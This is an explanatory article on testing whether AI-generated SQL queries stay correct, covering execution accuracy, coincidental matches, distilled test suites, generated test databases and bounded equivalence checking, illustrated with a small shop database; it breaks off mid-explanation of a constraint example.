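# Testing whether AI-written database queries stay correct when the data, the wording or the data quality changes

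## Turning a question into a database query, and judging the result

A text-to-SQL system takes a question in ordinary language, such as "How many orders came in during March?", and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of a database. The database program runs the query and returns the answer. This is useful because many analysts and product managers need figures from a database but cannot write SQL. In *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) trace the field from hand-written rules and templates, through neural networks trained for the task, to today's systems, which are based on large language models.

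For the same reason, they cannot check it. A query with a misspelt column name visibly fails, but one that runs and returns a believable number may still answer a different question from the one the user asked. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) call such cases "deceptive failures" in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. Some of these queries give the right number today but a wrong one next month, once the rows have changed.

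### Tables, keys and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each column has a name and holds one kind of value, and each row records one thing. A small shop might need only two tables, one for customers and one for orders.

**customers**

| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Caro |

**orders**

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
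| 1 | 1 | 2026-01-12 | 40 | paid |
| 2 | 1 | 2026-02-03 | 25 | paid |
| 3 | 1 | 2026-03-20 | 60 | cancelled |
| 4 | 2 | 2026-02-14 | 30 | paid |
| 5 | 2 | 2026-03-05 | 50 | paid |
| 6 | 3 | 2026-03-28 | 70 | paid |

In the customers table, `customer_id` is a primary key, meaning no two rows may share a value. The number 1 therefore still identifies one person if a second Ana signs up. The orders table uses the same number as a foreign key. Every order must have one that matches a row in customers, so the database rejects an order for customer 9. Other cells in orders may be empty, which SQL marks as NULL. The tables, their columns and the rules that link them make up the schema. The rows printed above are one database instance, and the same schema could hold many others.

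Suppose the owner asks how much each customer has paid. This query gives the answer:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.amount) AS total_paid
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name;
```

The `JOIN` pairs each order with the customer whose number it contains, which gives six combined rows. `WHERE` filters out order 3, which Ana cancelled, leaving five rows. `GROUP BY` groups those rows by customer, and `SUM` adds up the amounts in each group. `SUM`, `COUNT` and `AVG` (the average) are aggregates, functions that compute one value from many rows. The result is 65 for Ana, 80 for Ben and 70 for Caro.

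If the `WHERE` line is missing, the query still runs without an error, but Ana's total becomes 125, making her the shop's biggest customer instead of Ben.

### Single-pass systems and agents

The simpler design works in a single pass. The model receives the schema and the question, perhaps with some notes, and writes the query once. Hong, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Database Interfaces*, divide the work into understanding the question, finding the tables and columns it refers to, and writing SQL that runs. Dave and colleagues put the task as a formula, in which the system picks the most probable query $Q$ given the question $q$ and the schema $S$:

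$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

The schema does not contain the rows. It shows that orders have a status, but not whether the shop stores a paid order as `paid`, `PAID` or `P`, so a model given only the schema has to guess.

Developers have two common remedies. One is to use the model within a fixed series of steps. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (August 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which one stage narrows thousands of columns to a candidate set, another writes several queries, another repairs those that fail to run, and the last selects from the remaining queries by vote. The other remedy is an agent, a model that chooses its own next step. It can look up tables, run a trial query, read the result or error message, and revise the query.

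*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines QUVI, an agent that queries a database through a semantic layer, a hand-curated vocabulary of business terms that sits between the user and the tables. One tool lists the vocabulary, another translates a structured request in those terms into SQL and returns it with some preview rows, and a third runs the final query and ends the task. The translator cannot express every query, so the agent typically calls it several times, takes the real table and column names from its output, and writes the final SQL itself. When the researchers replaced the translator with a plain lookup of those names, success rose in all eight settings they tried, significantly in six. The agent needed access to the schema, and the automatic translation mostly hindered it.

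The fairest way to measure how much an agent gains over a single pass is to hold the model fixed. On the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a benchmark of business databases, a prompting method called DAIL-SQL scored 2.20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the lab's own agent scored 12.98% with a GPT-4o model. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports a much larger gap, comparing the same 2.2% with 94.15% for its agent, QUVI. But QUVI ran on a much newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and its semantic layer held knowledge about each database that the simpler methods never received, as the paper points out. The 94.15% therefore reflects the agent, the model and the semantic layer together.

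### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

A benchmark for these systems is a collection of questions, each paired with a database and a human-written query that counts as correct, called the reference query. Three benchmarks appear often in this field.

Spider, released in 2018, tests whether a system can handle database schemas it has never seen. It has 10,181 questions over 200 databases from 138 subject areas. The databases are small, averaging about 2,000 rows. By 2025 the best score on Spider was 91.2%, according to *Spider 2.0* (Lei and colleagues, 2025).

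BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 larger databases, totalling 33.4 gigabytes. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* explains that the benchmark keeps the untidy values of the original data. Many questions come with "evidence", a written hint such as the rule that a loan requires an account of type "owner". Thinking Machines put the top of the BIRD leaderboard at 82% in August 2026, compared with 92.96% for data engineers and database students. General-purpose models without special tuning were lower on the leaderboard in June, when The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gave 80.04% for Google's specialised system and about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a subset of BIRD that experts had corrected, Thinking Machines' own model reached 92.97% by voting among 16 attempts, slightly above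 the human score, which was measured on BIRD's original questions.

Spider 2.0, released in late 2024, moved to company-scale databases, often with more than 1,000 columns, where a correct query can exceed 100 lines. It began with 632 problems. Most published scores are for Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 questions hosted on the cloud database Snowflake. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.58% on that set. By May 2026 the best entry, Genloop Sentinel v2 Pro, scored 96.70%, according to a leaderboard snapshot in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026).

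The benchmark built to be hardest now has the highest score, which is odd. This may be partly because a team can write a semantic layer for each database in the set, as QUVI's developers did. A company buying such a system would have to pay for that work again on its own data. The *Cost-Aware* paper gives a more direct reason for caution. Three systems that score between 63% and 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored only 27% to 37% on the paper's new benchmark, DevRev, by that benchmark's own measure of accuracy.

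### What the score measures

Apart from the DevRev figures, these percentages are execution accuracy: the share of questions for which the generated query and the reference query return the same result on the benchmark's database. For $N$ questions,

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i) \,\right]$$

Here $\hat{Q}_i$ is the generated query for question $i$, $Q_i$ is the reference query, $D_i$ is the database instance for that question, and $f(Q, D)$ is the result of running query $Q$ on $D$. The bracket equals 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise.

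An older measure, exact match, compared the queries rather than their results. It marked a query wrong for listing two conditions in the opposite order, even though the order makes no difference to the result. Execution accuracy avoids this problem by comparing results, and *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason modern benchmarks prefer it.

Scoring also requires a definition of "the same result". If the question is who has paid for an order at the shop, one reasonable query returns five rows: Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben, Caro. Another adds the word `DISTINCT`, which removes repeats, and returns three. These results match only if the scorer ignores duplicates. When two customers tie for the highest total and the query returns only one row, either name is defensible, and BIRD's maintainers changed their scoring in 2023 to accept either. Spider 2.0's maintainers first released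 one reference query per task, then found, as *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) recounts, that many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results. They have been updating the scoring since.

The score also depends on the reference queries being correct. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of BIRD's development questions and 27% of Spider's contain an annotation error.

Even with perfect references and a perfect scorer, execution accuracy looks at one database instance per question. What a user wants is closer to semantic equivalence. Two queries are semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every valid database instance, meaning every set of rows that obeys the rules of the schema. Writing $\mathcal{D}(S)$ for all the valid instances of schema $S$,

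$$Q_1 \equiv Q_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(Q_1, D) = f(Q_2, D) \ \text{ for every } D \in \mathcal{D}(S)$$

Take the question "How many customers have paid for at least one order?" and two candidate queries:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid';

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers;
```

Both queries return 3 on the shop's data. The second counts every customer, so it is right only because all three have paid for something. If the shop gains a fourth customer, Dan, who has not ordered yet, the second query returns 4 while the first still returns 3. Execution accuracy on the original rows would count this coincidental match as correct. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicates and NULLs among the conditions that expose such errors, and a fixed test database may contain neither.

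Whether two queries are equivalent depends on the rules the database enforces as well as the text of the SQL. For example, counting the rows in orders gives the same number as joining orders to customers and counting the resulting rows, on every valid instance, because each order must belong to exactly one existing customer. If the schema did not enforce that rule, an order with no matching customer would drop out of the join and the two counts would differ.

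### What should change, and what should not

Execution accuracy is measured with the rows, the schema and the wording of the question held fixed. In real use any of these can change, and what a correct system should do depends on which one changes.

When only the rows change, the query should stay correct without any editing. If Ben cancels order 5, the query for each customer's payments correctly returns 30 for him instead of 80. But an agent might have looked through the table earlier, seen that order 3 was the only cancelled one, and written `WHERE order_id <> 3` instead of filtering on status. Its query would have given the correct totals before Ben's cancellation but would still return 80 for him afterwards. Letting a model explore the data helps it find out how the shop spells `paid`, but it can also lead the model to write a query that works only for the current rows.

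A change of schema calls for the opposite, a new query that returns the same answer. Suppose the shop moves cancelled orders into their own table and deletes the status column. The old query now fails, and the new one has to leave out the status filter and still show that Ana has paid 65. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) turned this into a test in *Same Data, Different Schemas*. They generated ten schemas from one conceptual design for a social-media site, some with every kind of account in one table and others with a table for each kind, and filled all ten with the same facts. They then asked the same questions of each version. If two versions give different answers to a question, at least one of the queries is wrong, so the test can reveal errors without a reference query.

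Rewording a question should change neither the meaning of the query nor the answer. "What has each customer paid in total?" and "Total of paid orders per customer, please" may produce SQL that looks quite different, which is fine as long as the queries are equivalent. Testers need to avoid rewordings that change the question. "What has each customer *ordered* in total?" is a different question, and its answer should bring Ana's cancelled order back in. Dave and colleagues describe one safeguard, a framework called SQL2NL that generates rewordings from the reference query and the schema to preserve the intended meaning.

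Some questions have no single right query. "Who is our best customer?" is ambiguous, because Ana has placed the most orders but Ben has paid the most money. A good system would ask the owner which meaning they intend. "Which customer lives furthest from the shop?" is unanswerable, because the database holds no addresses. Here a good system would abstain, that is, decline to write a query, and ideally say what is missing. Execution accuracy gives no credit for either response, because it only compares a query's result with the reference result. A sensible clarifying question therefore scores the same as a wrong query, while a lucky guess gets full marks.

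Alrashed and colleagues separate writing a query from checking it, using a verifier that judges whether the SQL fits the question without seeing a reference answer. Their checks caught 64% of a strong generator's errors, and a system can use these warnings to withhold answers. This helps with doubtful queries in general, but a system can withhold an answer without noticing that the question has two meanings and asking about them. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems ask, using tasks with ambiguous requests and follow-up questions that the system has to work through with a simulated user. GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, completed 8.67% of the full set of tasks in the conversational mode and 17.00% when it could act as an agent.

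## Wrong queries that return the right answer on one database

Suppose the shop's owner wants the average number of orders per customer, counting everyone in the customers table. A text-to-SQL system might write either of these queries:

```sql
-- Query A
SELECT COUNT(*) * 1.0 / COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders;

-- Query B
SELECT (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders) * 1.0
     / (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers);
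```

Query A divides the number of orders by the number of different customers who appear in the orders table. Query B divides the number of orders by the number of rows in customers. (Multiplying by 1.0 keeps the decimals.) Ana, Ben and Caro have placed six orders between them, so both queries return 2.0. If the customers table also includes Dan, the fourth customer from the earlier example, who has no orders, query A still returns 2.0 because Dan never appears in orders, while query B returns the correct 1.5.

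Query A was a coincidental match on the original rows, meaning a wrong query that returns the same result as the reference query because the database lacks the rows that would expose the error. The copy that includes Dan is a counterfactual database, which has the same schema and rules but different rows. It is also a separating database for these two queries because they return different results on it. Most changes to the rows would not separate them, since only a customer with no orders exposes the error. For example, both queries return 16 ÷ 3 if Ana places ten more orders, and 7 ÷ 4 if a new customer signs up and orders once.

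In an even simpler example from *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024), one query lists the names of all dogs and another adds `WHERE age < 10`, but both return the same list because no dog in the database is ten or older. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a generated query that lacked a required `DISTINCT` but passed because the benchmark's database happened to contain no duplicates. Wrong queries are especially likely to pass when the correct result is empty, as Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) point out in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*. The shop has no orders from May, so a query for paid orders that month returns the same empty table as the correct query for cancelled orders.

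A wrong query is more likely to return the right answer on a small database. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, put realistic bugs into correct queries and ran them on synthetic retail databases of different sizes. The share of buggy queries that matched the reference result was 29.2% with 50 customers, 0.8% with 500 and 0.24% with 5,000. A large database gives less protection than these numbers suggest, because a query about one city in one year may read only a few of its rows.

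### What extra databases add

The obvious remedy is to compare the two queries on several databases. If a tester randomly fills the shop's tables with three customers and six orders, giving each order to any of the three with equal chance, at least one customer will have no orders in about 26% of the databases, and queries A and B will disagree.

In general, if each database exposes an error with probability $p$, independently of the others, the error survives one database with probability $1-p$ and survives $k$ of them with probability

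$$\Pr(\text{error survives}) = (1-p)^k$$

If each database independently has a probability $p = 0.3$ of exposing a wrong query, testing on $k = 5$ databases would miss about 17% of wrong queries ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). Getting the miss rate below 1% takes 13 databases.

The formula is too optimistic when the databases are not independent, which is often the case. Databases from one generator tend to have the same gaps. If the generator gives every customer at least one order, none of its databases will expose query A. An average value of $p$ doesn't show this problem. Suppose half of all errors have $p = 0.6$ and the generator can never expose the other half. The average is still 0.3, but after five databases about 51% of the errors remain undetected.

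In Rai and colleagues' data, 29.5% of buggy queries passed on one database, and 16.8% still passed after two more were added. If the added databases had been equally strict and fully independent, about 2.6% would have passed all three ($0.295^3$). Each added database was a copy of the original with a single edit, so it kept most of the original's gaps. One type of bug, in which the query counts all customers, passed 40.0% of the time both before and after the copies were added. The researchers had an edit designed to catch that bug by adding customers without orders, but the copies they drew at random caught no more cases of it. When they picked copies knowing which bugs to look for, only 1.5% of all buggy queries passed.

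That last figure overstates how well the method works in practice, since a tester normally doesn't know what mistakes a model will make. But it suggests that choosing databases well helps more than adding many of them.

### Distilled test suites

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, describe a way to choose the databases before seeing any model's queries. They make many slightly wrong versions of the reference query, called neighbour queries. Then they look for a small set of databases where each neighbour gives a different result from the reference query on at least one database. They expect this set to also catch the wrong queries that models write.

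A program makes each neighbour by changing one thing in the reference query. It may swap a comparison or a column name, change a number by 1, replace a piece of text, or delete part of the query. Suppose the shop's question is "Which orders were for at least 50?", amounts are whole numbers, and the reference query filters on `amount >= 50`. On the original rows, this query returns orders 3, 5 and 6.

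| Neighbour's filter | Orders returned | Separated from the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| `amount > 50` | 3, 6 | yes, by order 5 |
| `amount >= 51` | 3, 6 | yes, by order 5 |
| `amount >= 49` | 3, 5, 6 | no |
| no filter | all six | yes |

A database can only distinguish the third neighbour from the reference query if it contains an order with an amount of exactly 49. The program makes only one change at a time because two changes can cancel out. For example, `amount > 49` is the same condition as `amount >= 50` when amounts are whole numbers. For Spider, the method produced an average of 94 neighbours per reference query.

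The generator then builds random databases, filling the tables in an order that respects the foreign keys. Customers come before orders, so each order can take its customer number from an existing customer. The generator draws other numbers from a range of roughly minus to plus nine quintillion and generates text from random characters. A number drawn this way would almost never be 49, so the generator also mixes in the values that appear in the reference query and close variants of them.

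The last step is selection. Writing $N(Q)$ for the neighbours of reference query $Q$, the goal is the smallest set of databases $S$ that separates every neighbour:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that for every } q \in N(Q) \text{ there is a } D \in S \text{ with } f(q, D) \neq f(Q, D)$$

Finding the smallest possible test suite is hard, so the program builds a distilled test suite by going through the random databases one at a time and keeping a database only if it separates a neighbour that none of the earlier ones did. From 1,000 random databases per schema, Zhong and colleagues kept 695 for Spider's 1,034 development questions, with an average of 42 per question. Running all the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

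A generated query passes if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in its suite. An equivalent query always passes, so if "correct" means strictly equivalent to the reference, the score can overstate a system's accuracy but never understate it.

#### How well the suites work

On Spider's own databases, 5% of the neighbours returned the same results as the reference query. After testing on 1,000 random databases, less than 1% still matched it, and most of those were equivalent to it. For example, `COUNT(*) > 1` and `COUNT(*) <> 1` mean the same thing for a group of rows, because a group always has at least one row.

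Separating neighbours is only a stand-in for catching real mistakes, so Zhong and colleagues also tried the suites on queries from 21 systems submitted to the Spider leaderboard. The person who built the suites had not seen any of those queries beforehand. Zhong and colleagues then checked by hand 100 queries that the suites accepted but a stricter comparison of the SQL text rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the reference query, so the true error rate for such cases is probably below 3%.

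They ran a much bigger check on WikiSQL, an older benchmark with very simple queries. Among about 200,000 generated queries, they found one that the suites wrongly accepted. The reference query returned the largest value in a column, and the model's query added a condition that the value be above 10. In every database in the suite, the largest value was above 10, so the extra condition never changed the result.

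The researchers used the suites as the standard to estimate how often a wrong query passes when it is tested on a single database. Across the 21 systems, ordinary execution accuracy was too high by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 9.0 at worst. The gap grew with difficulty, from an average of 3.6 points on the easiest questions to 11.0 on the hardest, where one system's accuracy was 17.6 points too high. These figures don't count wrong constants, such as names and numbers. Spider's official score ignored them at the time, so for a fair comparison the researchers passed any query that worked once they had put in the right ones.

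Testing on a single database ranked the systems in nearly the same order as testing on many. Zhong and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. It was 0.98 over all questions but 0.82 on the hardest ones. A single database was mostly good enough for telling a good system from a poor one, but less reliable for judging whether a particular complicated query was right.

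Later measurements with newer systems were higher, partly because the counting method differed. Rai and colleagues ran the suites on the output of eight published Spider systems and found that 8.1% to 14.9% of the answers that had passed on the original database failed on another database. They treat these figures as upper limits because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

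Ascoli and colleagues compared the structure of the two queries, without using extra databases, and treated different wordings as equivalent only where the schema guaranteed it. By that standard, execution accuracy wrongly accepted 10.0% to 23.0% of queries on Spider and 11.1% to 17.9% on BIRD, depending on the system. Their standard is the strictest of these. For example, counting the dogs' ID numbers gives the same answer as counting the rows unless an ID is missing. If the schema permits missing IDs, the method treats these queries as different, even if nobody would enter a dog without one.

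#### Where the suites fall short

The WikiSQL error points to a general weakness in the suites. They exercise every part of the reference query, but a model can add a condition that no neighbour query contains. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that someone could always construct a wrong query that passes. They had not seen models produce such queries deliberately or regularly, but recommended checking again later because developers would start to optimise for the new score.

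Random rows are also less likely to expose errors in long queries. In ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel, one query has 24 filter conditions. A random database can reveal that one is missing only if it contains a row that meets the other 23 and fails that one. Conditions on large counts are hard to test for a similar reason, since only a group of exactly 5,000 rows can distinguish "more than 5,000" from "more than 4,999". Zhong and colleagues estimated that their suites were reliable for all of Spider's development queries, but for only 76.3% of those in ATIS and 63.2% in Advising, a set of questions about university courses.

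The generated test data can also be impossible. The researchers give the example of a table of basketball results with one column for each team's score and another that records whether team A won. A query could find team A's wins using either the scores or the recorded result. But the generator doesn't enforce the relationship between the columns, so it may create a game that team A won with the lower score. The two queries then return different results, and the suite rejects one that would be correct for any real game.

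### Databases written from the question

A distilled test suite uses the reference query to make the neighbours and to choose values for the rows, so a mistake in that query carries over into the databases. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, April 2026) instead has a language model write a small database for each question. It gives the model the question, the schema and any hints from BIRD, but not the reference query.

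The first stage, schema selection, decides which tables and columns the database needs. A schema can have dozens of columns, and filling all of them makes mistakes more likely. SynSQL asks the model for the relevant columns three times, with a different amount of randomness each time, and keeps every column that appears in any answer. It then asks for up to three related columns in case something is missing. On BIRD, this cuts the average number of columns from about 76 to eight.

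In the second stage, the model is instructed to write rows of realistic data with edge cases and valid keys. A simple program then removes columns that don't belong and fills gaps with NULLs so that the database will load.

A critic, which is another call to a language model, then scores the result from 1 to 10 on six points:

- agreement with the hint
- valid keys
- coverage of the schema
- complexity
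- variety
- relevance to the question

If the average is below 8, the critic's comments go back to the second stage for another attempt, up to three times. For the question "Which country is the oldest driver from?", one of the critic comments was to include drivers born on the same day or very close together, which would show whether a query handles ties.

SynSQL generates tiny databases. For a question about which racetrack hosted the most recent Formula 1 race, it generated two tables with nine columns in total and 20 kilobytes of data, while BIRD's original database has 13 tables and takes up nearly 22 megabytes. A person can read the small one in a minute and work out the right answer by hand. Unlike random text, the rows also make sense together. For example, the circuit in Monza is in Italy.

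#### Compound execution accuracy

To score systems, Habibollah and Rafiei require a match on both databases. With $D_i$ for the original database and $D'_i$ for the generated one, compound execution accuracy is

$$\mathrm{EX}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i) \ \text{and}\ f(\hat{Q}_i, D'_i) = f(Q_i, D'_i) \,\right]$$

This score can never be higher than ordinary execution accuracy. It also still depends on the reference query $Q_i$, even though SynSQL doesn't need that query to generate the data.

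Habibollah and Rafiei tested ten text-to-SQL systems. The table gives the results with databases written by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Spider 2.0-SQLite is a set of 135 problems from Spider 2.0 that use the database program SQLite.

| Benchmark | System | Original database (%) | Both databases (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | OmniSQL | 66.75 | 58.54 | 8.21 |
| BIRD | RSL-SQL | 67.47 | 60.04 | 7.43 |
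| BIRD | Alpha-SQL | 69.23 | 60.43 | 8.80 |
| BIRD | CSC-SQL | 71.06 | 61.99 | 9.07 |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL | 72.10 | 65.76 | 6.34 |
| Spider | Graphix | 77.51 | 74.37 | 3.14 |
| Spider | C3 | 77.76 | 72.05 | 5.71 |
| Spider | DIN-SQL | 80.46 | 76.31 | 4.15 |
| Spider | DAIL-SQL | 80.66 | 77.56 | 3.10 |
| Spider 2.0-SQLite | OmniSQL | 12.59 | 9.62 | 2.97 |
| Spider 2.0-SQLite | GPT 5.4 | 40.00 | 29.63 | 10.37 |

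When a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the databases for Spider 2.0, GPT 5.4 lost even more: 14.07 points, or 19 of the 54 problems it had apparently solved. Across all benchmarks and data-writing models, the drops range from about 3 to 14 points.

Some of the drop in scores comes simply from having a second database of any kind. Habibollah and Rafiei also had the models write a database in one step, without schema selection or a critic. On BIRD, the full method produced drops roughly twice as large as those from the one-step databases. On Spider 2.0, the full method added little for GPT 5.4. With Gemini 3 Flash writing the data, the one-step databases already lowered GPT 5.4's score by 12.59 points, and the result with the full method differed by two problems.

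The rankings on BIRD and Spider 2.0 stayed the same. On Spider, C3 had been ahead of Graphix by a quarter of a point, but with the generated databases it fell more than two points behind. That lead was only two or three questions, so any change in the test might have reversed it. But other evidence also suggests that C3 got more of its correct answers by chance. When Rai and colleagues ran the distilled test suites, 14.1% of C3's passing answers failed, compared with 8.1% of Graphix's.

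Ascoli and colleagues offer an explanation. C3 prompts a general-purpose model, while Graphix is a smaller model trained on Spider's examples. In their tests, the general-purpose models more often wrote queries that rely on something the schema doesn't guarantee, such as a column having no repeated values. These assumptions are often true of the rows in the benchmark, so the queries still count as correct under execution accuracy.

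### Whether generated data is a fair test

A score could drop because the new database exposed real errors or because the database itself was broken or absurd. Habibollah and Rafiei report that 99% of SynSQL's databases loaded, had valid data and obeyed the schema's rules on keys, which suggests that few were broken. On BIRD, the databases that the models wrote in one step did at least 30 points worse.

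Another measure, the success rate, is the share of questions for which the reference query returns at least one row on the generated database. The best results were 82.07% on BIRD, 93.04% on Spider and 80.00% on Spider 2.0. On Spider's original databases the rate is 92.55%, so for about one question in 13 the reference query returns nothing, and any other query that returns nothing will match it. For example, one question asks for stadiums with a capacity between 5,000 and 10,000, and the database has none. Another asks about Alton airport, which the database stores with a stray space after the name, so the query doesn't find it.

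The success rate is a concern on BIRD, because the original databases reach 99.87%. Habibollah and Rafiei examined 500 BIRD questions and found 84 whose reference query returned nothing on the generated data. In 40 of these, schema selection had left out a column that the reference query uses. In the other 44, the generated values didn't fit the query. The researchers attributed 27 of those to SynSQL, which in one case had written `Prague 1` and `Prague 2` where the reference query looks for `Prague`. They attributed the remaining 17 to BIRD itself. For instance, one of its hints spells a superpower `cryokinesis`, but the reference query searches for `Cryokinesis`.

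Such failures can distort the score in either direction. Suppose a generated database stores `owner` in lower case but the reference query looks for `OWNER`, so it returns nothing. A system's query that also looks for `OWNER` returns nothing too, and passes without having been tested. A query that ignores case returns rows and fails, although it is arguably better. So some of the drop on BIRD may come from false alarms, while some real errors go unnoticed.

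The evidence that the generated databases miss errors is clearer. CSC-SQL's queries matched the reference on SynSQL's data for 68.12% of BIRD questions, but matched on both SynSQL's data and the original database for only 61.99%. A tester who used SynSQL's data in place of the original would therefore have accepted queries that fail on the original for about 6% of questions.

Of the answers that had passed on the original database, SynSQL's databases rejected 7.3% for C3 and 4.1% for Graphix, while the test suites rejected about twice as many, 14.1% and 8.1%. The ratio is roughly the same for DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL. The two studies may not have used identical outputs, and some of the suites' rejections are unfair. Still, one small database per question probably leaves many coincidental matches undetected. The model generating the rows doesn't have to include a customer like Dan, who has no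 orders, and a model that fails to handle this case in a query may also leave it out of the rows.

#### Rules that the schema leaves out

Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026) argue in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* that a database made from scratch can obey every rule in the schema and still be one that could never exist. Real databases also follow many unwritten rules, such as every patient having a name, and a made-up database ignores them. Kikot and colleagues therefore defend BIRD's practice of scoring on one real database, which rewards systems for learning the conventions of the data.

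The objection has some force in the shop example. The shop may create a customer record only when somebody places a first order. Then the database could never contain Dan, and a test that includes him would reject query A even though the query would always give the owner the right number. The schema would be the same whether or not the shop worked this way.

Kikot and colleagues instead take a few rows from the real database on which two candidate queries disagree, so the values are real too, and use them to decide which query is right. But the method requires the two queries to return different results on the full database, so it can't detect a wrong query that happens to return the same result as the right one.

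A compromise is to start with real rows and change them slightly. *SQLoom* (2026) describes a generator that starts with part of the original database. It copies rows under new primary keys, moves values close to the limits in the query, or adds related rows, such as extra orders for an existing customer. It keeps the result only if the declared rules still hold and the two queries return different results. In the shop example, copying Ana's row under customer number 4 would be enough. The new customer has no orders, so queries A and B would return different results.

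That leaves open whether such a customer is possible. *SpotIt+* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for unwritten rules in the example data to make the databases that a solver constructs more realistic. This should help keep ages and prices plausible, but it is riskier for the kind of error in query A. Every customer in the shop's original rows has placed an order, so a program that learned its rules from those rows alone could infer that every customer must have one. It would then exclude customers like Dan, whose rows are the only kind that expose the mistake.

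Chen and colleagues let the tester set which key rules the generated data must follow. Zhong and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that benchmark builders specify how to generate valid databases for their benchmarks. For the shop, that would mean asking the owner whether someone who has not placed an order can be a customer.

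## Proving that two queries differ, and finding errors in the reference query

If a generated query and the reference query return the same results on every test database, the tester can't tell whether the queries are equivalent or the databases lacked a row that would reveal a difference. Another approach treats the contents of the tables as unknowns and uses the two queries to solve for a database on which their results differ.

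### Why no program can settle every case

Renggli and colleagues point out that the equivalence of SQL queries is undecidable in general. No algorithm can take any two queries and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether they are equivalent.

No algorithm can decide whether any two SQL queries are equivalent, because SQL can describe the run of another program. Tables can record such a run step by step, and a query can return a row if they contain a complete, valid run that ends, and nothing otherwise. This query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that could decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved the corresponding result in 1950 for the logic on which SQL is based.

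Showing that two queries differ is easier than proving that they are equivalent. If they differ, a search through larger and larger databases will eventually find one on which they return different results. The search never ends for equivalent queries, because the tester can't rule out that a slightly larger database would reveal a difference. Some tools prove full equivalence, but only for a limited part of SQL, and when the queries differ, these tools don't produce a database that shows it.

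### What a bounded check proves

Bounded equivalence checking restricts the search to small databases. For a chosen number $K$, it asks whether two queries agree on every valid database with at most $K$ rows in each table:

$$Q_1 \simeq_K Q_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(Q_1, D) = f(Q_2, D) \ \text{ for every } D \in \mathcal{D}(S) \text{ with at most } K \text{ rows per table}$$

The bound limits the number of rows but not their contents, so even $K = 1$ covers far more databases than anyone could build and test.

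If two queries give different results on a one-row database, they are not equivalent, and checking larger databases cannot change that. The shop's two ways of counting paying customers already differ at $K = 1$. With one customer and no orders, the correct query returns 0 and the query that counts all customers returns 1. If the check finds no difference, the queries are known to be equivalent only on databases within the bound. Suppose one query lists customers with more than five orders and another lists those with more than six. Both return nothing when the orders table has at most five rows, so they count as equivalent at $K = 5$, but they differ when a customer has exactly six orders.

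*VeriEQL* (2024) introduced a checker of this kind that handles NULLs, sorting and rules such as keys. SpotIt (Klopfenstein et al., ICLR 2026) extends VeriEQL to evaluate text-to-SQL systems.

### One row and two queries

The SpotIt paper explains the method with a table R that has two columns, a whole-number `id` and a date of birth, and these two queries:

```sql
-- Query 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;

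-- Query 2
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

With $K = 1$, the table has one symbolic row, $(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for the unknown `id` and $x_2$ for the unknown date. Each query can return at most one row. Call the possible result rows $r_1 = (x_3)$ and $r_2 = (x_4)$, and write $\mathrm{Del}(r)$ to say that row $r$ is absent from the result. Query 1 then becomes this constraint:

$$\big(x_1 > 1 \rightarrow x_3 = x_1 \wedge \neg \mathrm{Del}(r_1)\big) \ \wedge \ \big(x_1 \le 1 \rightarrow \mathrm{Del}(r_1)\big)$$

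In words, if the `id` is above 1, the result contains it, and otherwise the result is empty. Query 2 gives the same constraint with 2 in place of 1:

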